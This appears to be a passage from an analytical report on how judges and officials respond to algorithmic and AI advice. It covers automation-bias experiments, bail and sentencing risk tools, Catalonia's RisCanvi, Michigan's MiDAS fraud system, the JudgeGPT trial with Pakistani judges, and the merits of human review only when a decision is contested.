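In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66.2% of people who judged before seeing the rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. But once the 74 people who had judged first saw the AI's rating, which contradicted the witnesses, the number who were right fell from 49 to 32. The difference between the two groups was then small enough to be due to chance.

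Few participants accepted the wrong rating. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did so, while 67 chose "medium". The wrong rating had still turned many clear judgments into doubtful ones, so counting only acceptances would understate automation bias. An official who can only grant or refuse a claim cannot choose "medium", so some of that doubt would lead to wrong decisions.

The second experiment confirmed that wrong AI ratings influence people's judgments, shifting them by about ten points on a 100-point scale. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen the AI's rating put guilt at 18.1 on average, and those who had seen it put guilt at 28.2. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. Both groups' averages stayed on the correct side of the scale.

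The evidence that correct advice helps was weaker. In the first experiment, people who had seen a correct rating were much more likely to judge both of those cases correctly. In the second, they were only 2 to 3.5 points closer to the right end of the scale, and the difference was not statistically significant. Agudo and colleagues infer that correct AI support is less beneficial than it seems, while incorrect support does real damage. The second experiment's design probably explains some of this imbalance, because correct advice can add little when five clear statements already point the right way. The first experiment included ambiguous statements and found a large benefit, and real case files are often ambiguous.

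### Advice and prejudice

Advice can affect some people's cases more than others, and an average can hide this. Green and Chen looked for such differences in a study that remains the usual starting point. They built a risk tool from the records of 47,141 defendants whom courts had released before trial. They then asked 554 online workers to estimate, in steps of 10%, how likely each of 25 defendants was to miss court or be arrested again. Only some of the workers saw the tool's score.

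The researchers scored each prediction as 1 minus the square of its distance from the outcome, counting a violation as 1 and no violation as 0, so a prediction of 50% always scores 0.75. Workers averaged 0.756 without the tool and 0.786 with it, while the tool alone averaged 0.807. The share of defendants wrongly rated above the 50% threshold was 17.7% for workers without the tool, 14.8% for workers with it and 10.1% for the tool alone. The tool's advice improved workers' predictions, but they would have done better on both measures by copying it.

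The workers also could not tell how accurate the tool was. Their ratings of its accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on the defendants they saw, and the workers most confident in their own predictions did slightly worse than the rest.

To measure influence, Green and Chen compared the two groups' average predictions for the same defendant:

influence = (average with the score − average without it) ÷ (the score − average without it)

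If workers without the tool estimate 30%, the tool gives 50%, and workers who see it estimate 42%, the influence is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. The average influence was 0.61.

When the tool gave a lower risk than people would have given alone, its influence was about the same for black and white defendants. When it gave a higher risk, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Workers also predicted a higher risk than the tool did in 30% of predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Green and Chen attributed these higher predictions to facts such as prior convictions, which were more common among the black defendants. The tool had already counted those facts, so the workers counted them twice.

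Later work supports only part of this. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested people who made a prediction, saw the score and then revised their prediction. It found the same racial difference in how much the score influenced people, but not the pattern of predicting above the score for black defendants and below it for white ones.

Two experiments on assessing schoolteachers distinguished prejudice from deference to algorithms. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some believed that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Those who believed it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it, and the researchers concluded that there was no automation bias. In the second experiment, participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged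 to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and again the source made no significant difference. The comparison detects only whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts, so people who followed both too readily would appear unbiased.

A more recent experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), tried to counter prejudice by showing people a chart of an AI's supposed ethnic bias. It asked 48 members of the US public to grant or deny parole in invented cases. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with both a recommendation and the chart. The recommendations were simulated and right exactly half the time.

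Participants agreed with the plain recommendations 58.85% of the time and with the explained ones 56.61% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The study counted agreement whether or not the AI was right. Because the recommendations were balanced, a person who ignored them would have agreed with about half of them, so the advice changed roughly nine decisions in 100. Overall accuracy stayed close to 60% throughout.

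Daish and colleagues report a large gain in fairness. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on black and on white candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points when people worked alone to 16.7 with plain advice and 11.1 with the charts. The unequal number of decisions makes this hard to interpret. By chance alone, an unprejudiced person who gets 60% of decisions right would show an average gap of about 27 points on 8 decisions, 19 on 16 and 14 on 32. The researchers judged from a simulation they ran beforehand that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but most of the reported improvement is about what chance would produce.

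### Why the results conflict

Automation bias can be large in medicine. Agudo and colleagues cite a study of drug prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9% when a support system gave wrong advice. Legal experiments have generally found less automation bias, and their results vary partly because their designs differ.

One difference is whether people give their own answer before or after seeing the AI's. Committing first gives them a view to defend, which they may never form if they see the AI's answer first. In an experiment on predicting reoffending, seeing an algorithm's predictions did not significantly change people's assessments, but a follow-up experiment found that people anchored on the scores.

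Researchers also differ in what they tell participants about the system. Grgić-Hlača and her co-authors stated the 68% accuracy rate with every prediction, and they suspect that such a modest figure discouraged people from switching. Agudo's team gave no rate, because officials who use such systems usually don't receive one. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court has required that judges who see scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, also receive warnings about its performance.

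Feedback seems to affect accuracy less than one might expect. *Man and machine* argues that lay people looked unusually good at predicting crime in an earlier experiment because they were told the true outcome after every case. Yet participants in the main study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues received no feedback and reached 60.2% accuracy, close to the earlier experiment's 62.1%. Courts are closer to the condition without feedback, since a judge rarely learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

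The choice of participants is harder to correct for. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) warns that online workers don't represent experts and only make predictions, while experts make decisions with consequences. Agudo's team used lay people partly because earlier research had found that they behave like professionals. That may not hold for legal reasoning. *Silicon Formalism* recounts an experiment in which judges were swayed more than students by a sympathetic defendant and less by precedent. Judges also work from police reports, victims' statements and other untidy material, while laboratory participants typically get a short list of relevant facts.

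Nearly all this research concerns scores or one-line recommendations, whereas a language model's draft includes reasons. Daish and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice but did not make them more accurate. The reasons in a draft may therefore persuade reviewers without helping them spot mistakes.

Experiments with language models have started to include people with legal training. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to work with or without an AI assistant, and Worledge and colleagues tested theirs on law students. To measure how far people defer to a tool, an experiment would need to give them drafts with known mistakes, because comparing people with and without the tool can't by itself show this.

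### Making the reviewer decide first

An obvious remedy for deference is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it is meant to make people reason before they see a quick answer. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested it on predictions about defendants awaiting trial. People who made a prediction and then revised it after seeing the algorithm's score were more accurate than those who saw the score first and those who never saw it.

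Agudo's results are less encouraging, since the people who judged first lost most of their advantage once they saw the wrong rating. The two findings are compatible. Green and Chen measured accuracy across all cases, and a reasonably good tool will correct more first answers than it turns from right to wrong. Agudo's team isolated the cases in which the tool was wrong, which are the cases a legal system employs reviewers to catch.

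Recording a reviewer's first answer therefore protects the claimant only if that answer still counts after the reviewer sees the AI's. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the human decide, using the AI as a second opinion, and sending disagreements to another person or a committee. In the example of 100 benefit claims, that other person or committee would review 15 files.

Minnesota Lawyer (2026) describes a federal judge in Texas, Rodriguez, who sometimes decides a case in a familiar area of law before having AI draft the ruling. This keeps the AI's draft from influencing the judge's initial view of the outcome. The draft may not provide much of a second opinion, though, because a draft meant to justify a conclusion is unlikely to challenge it.

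Having officials record their own decision before they see the AI's draft takes considerably more time than having them check the draft. Suppose an official needs 30 minutes to decide a file alone, 10 minutes to check a draft, and 5 minutes to compare a recorded decision with a draft. For 1,000 files, working without AI takes 500 hours and checking drafts takes 167. Deciding first and then comparing takes 583 hours, which is longer than working without AI. An office might accept that for decisions about prison, where a second opinion could be worth the extra time, but it would be hard to justify for parking fines.

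To save time, officials could decide first in only a random tenth of the files and check the AI's drafts in the rest. This would take 208 hours on the same assumptions. It leaves most files exposed to the AI's influence, but it gives the office a baseline for interpreting the agreement rate. If officials match the AI in 85% of the sampled files before seeing its answer, and in 97% of the others, the office can estimate that the AI is shifting about 12 decisions in every 100. Someone else can then re-examine the sampled files in which the official and the AI disagreed to find out which was wrong.

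## What judges and officials do with AI advice at work

In studies of judges at work, the judges often override a computer's advice. Officials in high-volume systems seem to override it much less often, though the evidence on them is thinner and harder to interpret. The decisions of these judges and officials can keep people in jail or stop their benefits, whereas participants in laboratory experiments lose little by following or rejecting the advice.

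### A randomised trial of bail advice

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest on what terms the person can leave jail before trial. The judge can set a signature bond, which requires no payment, or cash bail, which the person must deposit before release. The county tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of either a signature bond or cash bail.

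*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge saw the PSA's recommendation in a random half of the cases and decided the others without it.

*Man and machine* reports that judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time. In the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published, however, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, and showing the recommendation changed the judge's decision in a net 6 cases out of 100.

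The judge rejected harsh advice more often than lenient advice. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge chose a signature bond in 57% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 48% after seeing it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 11% after seeing it. Overall, about 25% of people received cash bail whether or not the judge saw the recommendation.

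Researchers can't easily tell which of these decisions were mistakes, because if the judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. This is called the selective labels problem, and randomisation solves part of it. Suppose each group contains 100 people, and the same number in each would commit a crime on a signature bond. If 12 people in one group receive a signature bond and offend, and only 10 do in the other, the judge must have imposed cash bail on two more would-be offenders in the second group. Researchers can calculate that difference without knowing the total number of would-be offenders.

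Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between decisions with and without the PSA, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. Since the advice changed so few decisions, it could not have changed the error rate by much. The trial may understate the effect of advice, because the same judge decided both groups of cases and could have learned from the visible scores to predict the hidden ones.

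The researchers also estimated that the PSA's recommendations, if applied automatically, would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did, especially on non-white people. They tested a language model as a replacement for the judge, and it also did worse than the judge, though the paper dates from 2024 and current models are much stronger.

### Kentucky and Virginia

Dane County tested a tool on one court's cases, while Kentucky and Virginia introduced theirs statewide, hoping to jail fewer people. Judges in both states rejected many of the lenient recommendations.

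In 2011, Kentucky made a risk assessment compulsory in bail decisions. For defendants with low or moderate risk, the default became release without a money deposit, but judges could depart from it. According to a policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its pre-reform level. The median judge departed from the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges followed it for more than 70% of these defendants, while others almost never did.

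Virginia's sentencing tool identified the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders, whom the state wanted judges to divert from prison or jail to alternatives such as probation. The median judge diverted only about 40% of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Among all offenders eligible for assessment, the diversion rate was 34% before statewide adoption and 33% after.

The scores still influenced sentences. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders who scored just below the cutoff for a diversion recommendation with those who scored just above it. The two groups had nearly the same risk, so a sharp difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But people with higher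 scores received longer sentences, which offset the leniency towards people with low scores, so sentences didn't get shorter overall. There was also no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

The defendant's youth explains many of the overrides. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. If judges had followed the tool in every case, the chance of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. A judge who gives a lighter sentence to a 19-year-old with a high score may agree with the prediction but think it shouldn't decide the sentence.

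That makes it hard to call the overrides errors. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may have overestimated how badly judges predict crime, because it counted decisions made for other reasons as bad predictions. But judges also used their discretion unequally. They were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores, and racial disparities grew in the courts that relied on the tool most.

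### Whether overrides beat the algorithm

Bail is a cleaner test than sentencing because in some places the law allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city with such a rule, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020.

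The city's algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants and detention for the rest. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. They still responded to the advice, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them offend, even if the judge predicts crime very well. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that group with the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. Some of those low-scoring defendants had been in jail and had no chance to offend, so the researchers estimated their behaviour from the results of more lenient judges. The judges' defendants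 were comparable because the court assigned cases almost at random.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%.

The other 10% of judges, or roughly six people, did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. Their advantage seems to have come from facts it didn't use. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to cases in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.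 After hearing one, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in their results.

An agency therefore can't identify its good reviewers by counting overrides. It may not be able to do so from results either, since Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. The best judges also resembled the others in experience and political affiliation, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

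The finding appears to contradict the one from Dane County, where the judge made fewer errors than the PSA would have made alone, partly because the two studies made different comparisons. The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of people, and the judge imposed it on about 25%. Most people in the study would have caused no trouble, so a harsher rule would make more mistakes even if it ranked people by risk as well as the judge did. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of harshness by holding the release rate fixed. The Dane County judge may therefore have made fewer errors by being more lenient than the tool, without being better at telling risky people from safe ones.

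The 90% figure is based on the law's narrow aim, but bail judges may also care about a defendant's youth, as judges in Virginia did. To check for this, Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis for different ages, races and types of charge, and got similar results. This makes hidden aims a less likely explanation for the judges' poor performance, though it can't rule out every consideration a judge might have.

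### The case against over-reliance

*Man and machine*, by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, reviewed these studies and related work and concluded that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". It found at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that the frequent overrides, and the declining influence of the scores in Virginia, should ease lawyers' fears about automation bias.

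The conclusion is reasonable for the judges studied, but the evidence for it is narrow. The review covers risk scores in criminal justice, mostly in the United States, and deliberately leaves out document drafting and fully automated decisions. It draws on studies found through targeted searches and the reviewers' own knowledge, not an exhaustive search. Much of the underlying research is also weak. One meta-analysis of 22 studies found small reductions in incarceration where courts had introduced risk tools, but more than half of the studies were rated as having a serious risk of bias.

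A high override rate also doesn't rule out automation bias. Judges can reject half of the recommendations to detain and still accept bad ones among the rest. In Dane County, researchers tested whether the judge had become better at rejecting bad recommendations after seeing them, and found no sign of it.

A judge who follows a score is not always deferring to it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that judges invoked pretrial scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. If a judge cites a high score when jailing someone and ignores a low score in the next case, the record would show one agreement and one override, although the scores may have influenced neither decision.

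### Officials who rarely disagree

The best-known example of officials who seldom depart from a system comes from Catalonia, where prison staff use the risk tool RisCanvi. Agudo and colleagues, who imitated RisCanvi in their experiments, cite figures showing that staff disagree with it in only 3.2% of cases and that only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk reoffend. Staff confirm or modify each assessment without seeing the 18% figure.

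Together these numbers suggest that staff approve many bad predictions. If RisCanvi rated 200 prisoners as high-risk in 1,000 assessments, about 164 of those prisoners would not reoffend, but officials would change at most 32 of the 1,000 ratings. Even if every change corrected one of those 164 ratings, the other 132 prisoners would still be rated high-risk.

However, a high-risk rating isn't wrong just because the person doesn't reoffend. If 18% of prisoners with a high rating reoffend and only 5% of other prisoners do, the rating is informative, even though most prisoners who receive it don't reoffend. Prisons are also supposed to give high-risk prisoners more intensive help, which may be why some of them don't reoffend. An official who changed every high rating to a low one would be "right" about most of these prisoners but would make the system useless.

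The 3.2% figure doesn't show how often officials would have reached the same rating on their own, which in Dane County accounted for most of the agreement. If the same staff enter the information RisCanvi uses to calculate its rating, they can also influence the rating before they record any disagreement. RisCanvi also makes several predictions, and staff might question some of them much more often than others. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, covers five, including self-harm, violence in prison and violent reoffending.

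*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of RisCanvi, cites recent work which found that assessments are most accurate when trained professionals follow a structured method but can overrule the model. In practice, many prisoners have no current rating to overrule. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. Some had never been assessed, and others had assessments that had expired after six months.

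In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud, and for almost two years MiDAS could issue fraud findings without a decision by staff. In 2017 the agency published a review of its fraud findings from that period. It concluded that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 findings in which staff had some involvement. An earlier state review of 22,427 automated findings put the error rate at 93%, and many accounts of the scandal quote that figure.

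Human involvement may not explain why the error rate was half as high, because the cases were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Staff may have handled more of the cases in which the claimant had answered the agency's letters or the evidence was stronger, and those findings might have been more accurate even without human involvement. The agency's category of "some" human involvement could also cover anything from a full investigation to a minor clerical step.

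Even without a fair comparison, the 44% figure means that staff had a part in nearly 10,000 cases in which the agency still wrongly accused someone of fraud. The review can't show how many wrong accusations staff prevented, because it examined only cases that ended in a finding of fraud.

### An AI assistant for Pakistan's judges

Risk scores and fraud flags are older than language models. The largest field experiment with a language model in a court system is the JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan, which Mehmood and colleagues reported in July 2026. JudgeGPT, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and links its answers to the passages it used.

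The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups: 1,197 received JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it, 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and 182 received only the general course. Judges who took the JudgeGPT course sent about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those who had the tool but took the general course. The JudgeGPT course also moved judges towards tasks such as improving and summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where a made-up answer is harder to spot.

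Court statistics exist only for whole districts, so the researchers compared districts that had different shares of trained judges with access to JudgeGPT. A district with the median share, about 20%, resolved an estimated 1,848 (6.3%) more cases a year than it would have with none. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1% of the average rate. This evidence is weaker than a comparison of individual judges would be, and it covers only about nine months after the first judges received the tool.

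The trial tested JudgeGPT as a research and drafting assistant, and it did not issue verdicts. Judges chose when to consult it and what to ask. A judge could use it to tidy the wording of a judgment after deciding the case, or could ask it how to decide. The trial therefore shows that judges can work faster with such a tool, but not how far they defer to it.

The small fall in appeals is only partly reassuring, because many people never appeal against a wrong decision. A well-written judgment may also persuade a losing party to give up, even if it is wrong. Timing could also matter, because when a court resolves more cases towards the end of the year, some of the appeals will only appear in the next year's figures. Most importantly, the researchers counted appeals and not their outcomes. They note that it may take several years to see how many decisions the higher courts reverse.

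For a more direct measure of quality, a GPT model compared judgments that the same judge had written before and after the JudgeGPT trial began. The model preferred the later judgment in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and the specific course, and in 42% for judges without JudgeGPT. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as they agreed with each other, which gives the measure some credibility. But the model saw only the judgments and not the case files, so it could assess clarity and reasoning but not whether the judge believed the right witness.

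### Explaining the difference

The departure rates in the studies of scores and recommendations vary enormously.

| Setting | What the judge or official receives | How often they depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, bail | Recommendation of signature bond or cash bail | 24.5% of cases |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | Recommendation to release or detain | 18% of cases |
| Kentucky, bail | Legal default of release without a deposit, for low and moderate risk | About two-thirds of these defendants (median judge) |
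| Virginia, sentencing | Recommendation to divert from prison or jail | About 60% of these offenders (median judge) |
| Catalonia, prisons | Risk rating to confirm or modify | 3.2% of cases |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the Kentucky and Virginia figures cover only lenient recommendations. But the gap between the judges and the Catalan officials is too large for differences in measurement alone to explain.

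Workload alone does not seem to explain why officials agree with the machine, because the mid-Atlantic judges were also in a hurry and still overrode nearly one recommendation in five. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. A busy bail judge saves no time by agreeing, because announcing "release" takes as long as announcing "detain". Time pressure should make officials more likely to follow the machine mainly where disagreeing means extra work. That could be true of RisCanvi, where confirming a rating finishes the task and modifying it means choosing another.

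Professional independence must matter to some extent, since judges don't answer to a manager when they depart from a score. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) examines judges' resistance to another recidivism tool, and *Judging Risk* found that judges disagreed about whether to use risk assessment in sentencing at all. But independence explains only why judges can override a score, not why their decisions vary. In Virginia, where all these judges had the same powers, the strictest diverted about 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70%.

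A third possibility is that people follow or reject advice depending on who will be blamed. Many of the Virginia judges whom Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would have been harmless. Voters hear only about the first kind of mistake. Kentucky elects its trial judges and Virginia's legislature appoints them for eight-year terms, so judges in both states have reason to worry about blame. Jail populations fell sharply in New Jersey after a bail reform that included a risk tool. The governor appoints judges there, and two successive governors supported reform. But the reform also changed much else, so the method of appointment may not be the reason.

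Fear of blame does not fully explain why judges override advice, because it alone would lead judges everywhere to override lenient advice more than harsh advice. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia rejected most lenient recommendations, but those in Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city rejected about half of the harsh recommendations and only about one in nine of the lenient ones. Local habits about whom to jail probably influence overrides as well.

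The best evidence for the role of blame comes from Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, who studied what happened when Kentucky added recommendations to its risk scores in some cases but not others. The state had calculated scores for decades, so the recommendations gave judges little new information. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake, because the judge can point to it if the defendant commits a crime.

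Virginia's tool for sex offenders may have had a similar effect. The state designed it to allow longer sentences for people with high scores, with no reduction for low scores, but average sentences fell after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores gave judges political protection for leniency they already favoured.

The same reasoning predicts that an official will hesitate to depart from any recommendation on record. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this formally, treating a recommendation as a default that decision-makers are reluctant to depart from, whatever information it contains. Nobody seems to have tested this on RisCanvi's users, but if fear of blame drives them, they are likely to raise ratings more readily than they lower them.

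The form of the advice fits the overall pattern fairly well. Bail and sentencing judges receive a score or recommendation alongside the case, and must still make and announce their own decision. RisCanvi's users receive an assessment that becomes official when they press a button, and MiDAS could issue its findings with no human action. Kentucky is a partial exception, because its law made release the default, yet judges rejected it in most cases. But that default was set by statute, and judges still had to decide each defendant's bail rather than confirm an order a computer had prepared.

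No field study has compared the effects of a score and a finished draft on the same people, and the Catalan officials differ from American judges in their training, powers and the questions they answer. Comparing scores with drafts matters more now that language models can turn almost any advice into a finished document. A judge who disagrees with a bail score only has to announce a different decision, while one who disagrees with a drafted judgment has to write new reasons for the opposite result. The frequent overrides in the American studies are therefore weak evidence of how often judges would reject a complete draft.

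## Human review only when someone contests

Reviewers who must approve every AI verdict often have little time for each one. Under *escalation on contestation*, a human decides only the cases where someone affected by the verdict objects. The reviewer can spend much longer on each of these cases, and usually starts with the objector's account of what the AI got wrong.

### What sends a file to a human

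Suppose a benefits office's system refuses a claim because tax records show that the claimant earns a salary. The claimant lost the job in March, but the employer never reported it. An official who had to review every verdict would read the same records and could easily approve the refusal, while the claimant would see the mistake on opening the letter.

An office could also have the system send a case to a human whenever it reports low confidence in its answer. That helps when pages are missing or documents conflict, but the records here are clear, so the system would probably report high confidence. A random audit, in which staff re-examine a sample of files whether or not anyone has complained, would catch this refusal only if the sample happened to include it.

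The table compares these triggers in an invented office that issues 10,000 verdicts a year, 500 of them wrong.

| What sends a file to a human | Files a human reads | Wrong verdicts among them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; a human reads every file | 10,000 | 500 |
| The system reports low confidence | 1,000 | 200 |
| Random audit | 200 | 10 |
| An affected person objects | 600 | 150 |

In this example, one in four contested verdicts is wrong, compared with one in twenty overall, so reviewing contested verdicts is a good use of the reviewer's time. But it leaves 350 wrong verdicts in place and gives the office no reliable estimate of its overall error rate. The small audit does provide one (10 errors in 200 verdicts, or 5%). An office can combine the triggers, and they would probably find different errors, because the system's uncertainty depends on what is in the file, while an objection can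 add information that isn't.

### The argument for human-on-appeal

Cohen and colleagues wrote mainly about medicine, but they meant their argument to cover lending, criminal justice and other fields. They give six reasons to bring humans in on appeal instead of having them validate every AI decision.

One argument for reviewing only contested decisions is that scarce expertise goes further. In the hypothetical office, checking 10,000 drafts at 10 minutes each takes 1,667 hours, while hearing 600 objections at an hour each takes 600 hours. Appeals take less time unless more than one person in six objects. But the office saves time whenever someone doesn't object, whatever the reason. It could save as much time by hiding the appeal form as by improving the system, and its budget would look the same either way.

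Appeals can also reveal facts the system lacked, because the person affected knows things about the case that a routine reviewer would miss. The British motorists, for example, prove on appeal that they had already sold the car. Developers can then add the missing information to the system. But an office could often ask for such facts before it decides. A letter that set out the proposed refusal and gave the claimant two weeks to correct any errors would have caught the unreported job loss before any harm was done.

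Some faults can't be seen in a single case, so Cohen and colleagues suggest grouping similar appeals, much as US courts combine claims in a class action. They cite a hospital algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their medical needs. Black patients had cost less to treat, so the algorithm recommended fewer resources for them than for equally ill white patients. A reviewer with many such cases might notice the pattern, but those patients had little reason to appeal, because nothing about their own results would have looked wrong to them. Researchers found the bias by comparing the algorithm's scores with health records across many patients, which is closer to an audit than to an appeal.

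The third reason is that appeals give people a voice. Research in social psychology suggests that people see a procedure as fairer if it offers an appeal. Cohen and colleagues imagine a fertility clinic where an AI helps choose which embryo to implant. Patients who are young or can afford another attempt may accept its choice, while an older patient with few eggs left may badly want an embryologist to review it. An appeal lets people ask for a human when the decision matters most to them. But a procedure can seem fair and still be inaccurate. If claimants accept wrong refusals more calmly because they had a chance to appeal, appeals may protect the office more than the claimants. Green makes a similar complaint about human oversight in general.

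Cohen and colleagues also argue that involving a human in the first decision can make it worse, because human judges are less reliable than algorithms and may rely on biased information. Angelova and colleagues' findings on bail judges support this. But appeals go to humans too, which raises the question of why an official who would make the first decision worse should make the second one better.

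Whether human review does more good than harm depends on the mix of cases reviewed. The reviewer in the earlier example, who corrected half of the bad drafts but spoiled 3% of the good ones, would do slightly more harm than good by reading all 10,000 verdicts. If the same reviewer read only the 600 contested ones, they would remove 75 errors and add about 14. Appeals would do more harm than good only if the reviewer spoiled more than one in six of the correct verdicts that people contest. That is possible if the reviewer hears only from the claimant and nobody defends the AI verdict, but it is a much higher rate than the 3% at which reviewing every verdict already does net harm.

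A fifth reason is that a human on appeal can consider moral questions carefully, so the organisation doesn't have to "automate morality". But the system's designers have already automated it for everyone who doesn't appeal. If the system stops benefits after a missed appointment, they have decided whether caring for a sick parent counts as an excuse. Also, a human reviewer can weigh only what the rules allow. Britain's parking adjudicators must ignore mitigating circumstances, so they can't answer the moral question that a motorist raises.

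Finally, appeals can catch rare exceptions, such as the broken leg in the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of the professor and the cinema. Cohen and colleagues give the example of kidney allocation, where an algorithm may sensibly consider the distance between donor and recipient. But Hawaii is so far from the mainland that a reviewer might decide a patient there deserves different treatment.

Reviewers may also find exceptions too readily, as the bail judges seem to have done. When a resource is scarce, an exception for one person leaves someone else worse off. If the patient in Hawaii moves up the list, another patient moves down and isn't at the hearing to object. A public housing list would have the same problem. Cohen and colleagues think appeals are especially useful for allocating scarce resources, but appeals seem least trustworthy in those cases, because only one of the affected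 people takes part.

These are mostly arguments about what should happen. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that there was little direct evidence comparing different ways of involving humans, and cited one test of letting users appeal to an internal review board. The trials with judges in Dane County and Pakistan don't provide this comparison, because a judge decided every case in both. A direct test would randomly assign similar claims to two groups, one where a human reviews every verdict and one where a human reviews a verdict only on request. Independent experts would then decide a sample from each group afresh, including claims that nobody had contested.

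### What makes an appeal easy or hard

Two offices can offer the same right of appeal and have very different contest rates. Cohen and colleagues describe the design choice as between "glide paths" and "obstacle courses".

The first obstacle is a lack of information. People can't contest a decision they don't know about, and they struggle to answer reasons they haven't seen. A claimant told only "you do not meet the eligibility criteria" has to guess what to dispute, while one told "our records show that you have earned a salary since January" can reply in a sentence. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case (C-203/22) in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the system had actually used their data to reach the result, clear enough to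 let them challenge it, and that handing over the algorithm's formula would not be enough.

A deadline should reflect how long people need to gather evidence. Baseball players can decide whether to challenge a call in about two seconds because they saw the pitch and need no documents. A claimant who has to get a letter from a former employer may need weeks, however quickly the system made its decision. Longer deadlines also mean a longer wait for anyone else who relies on the result, such as a landlord or the next person on a waiting list.

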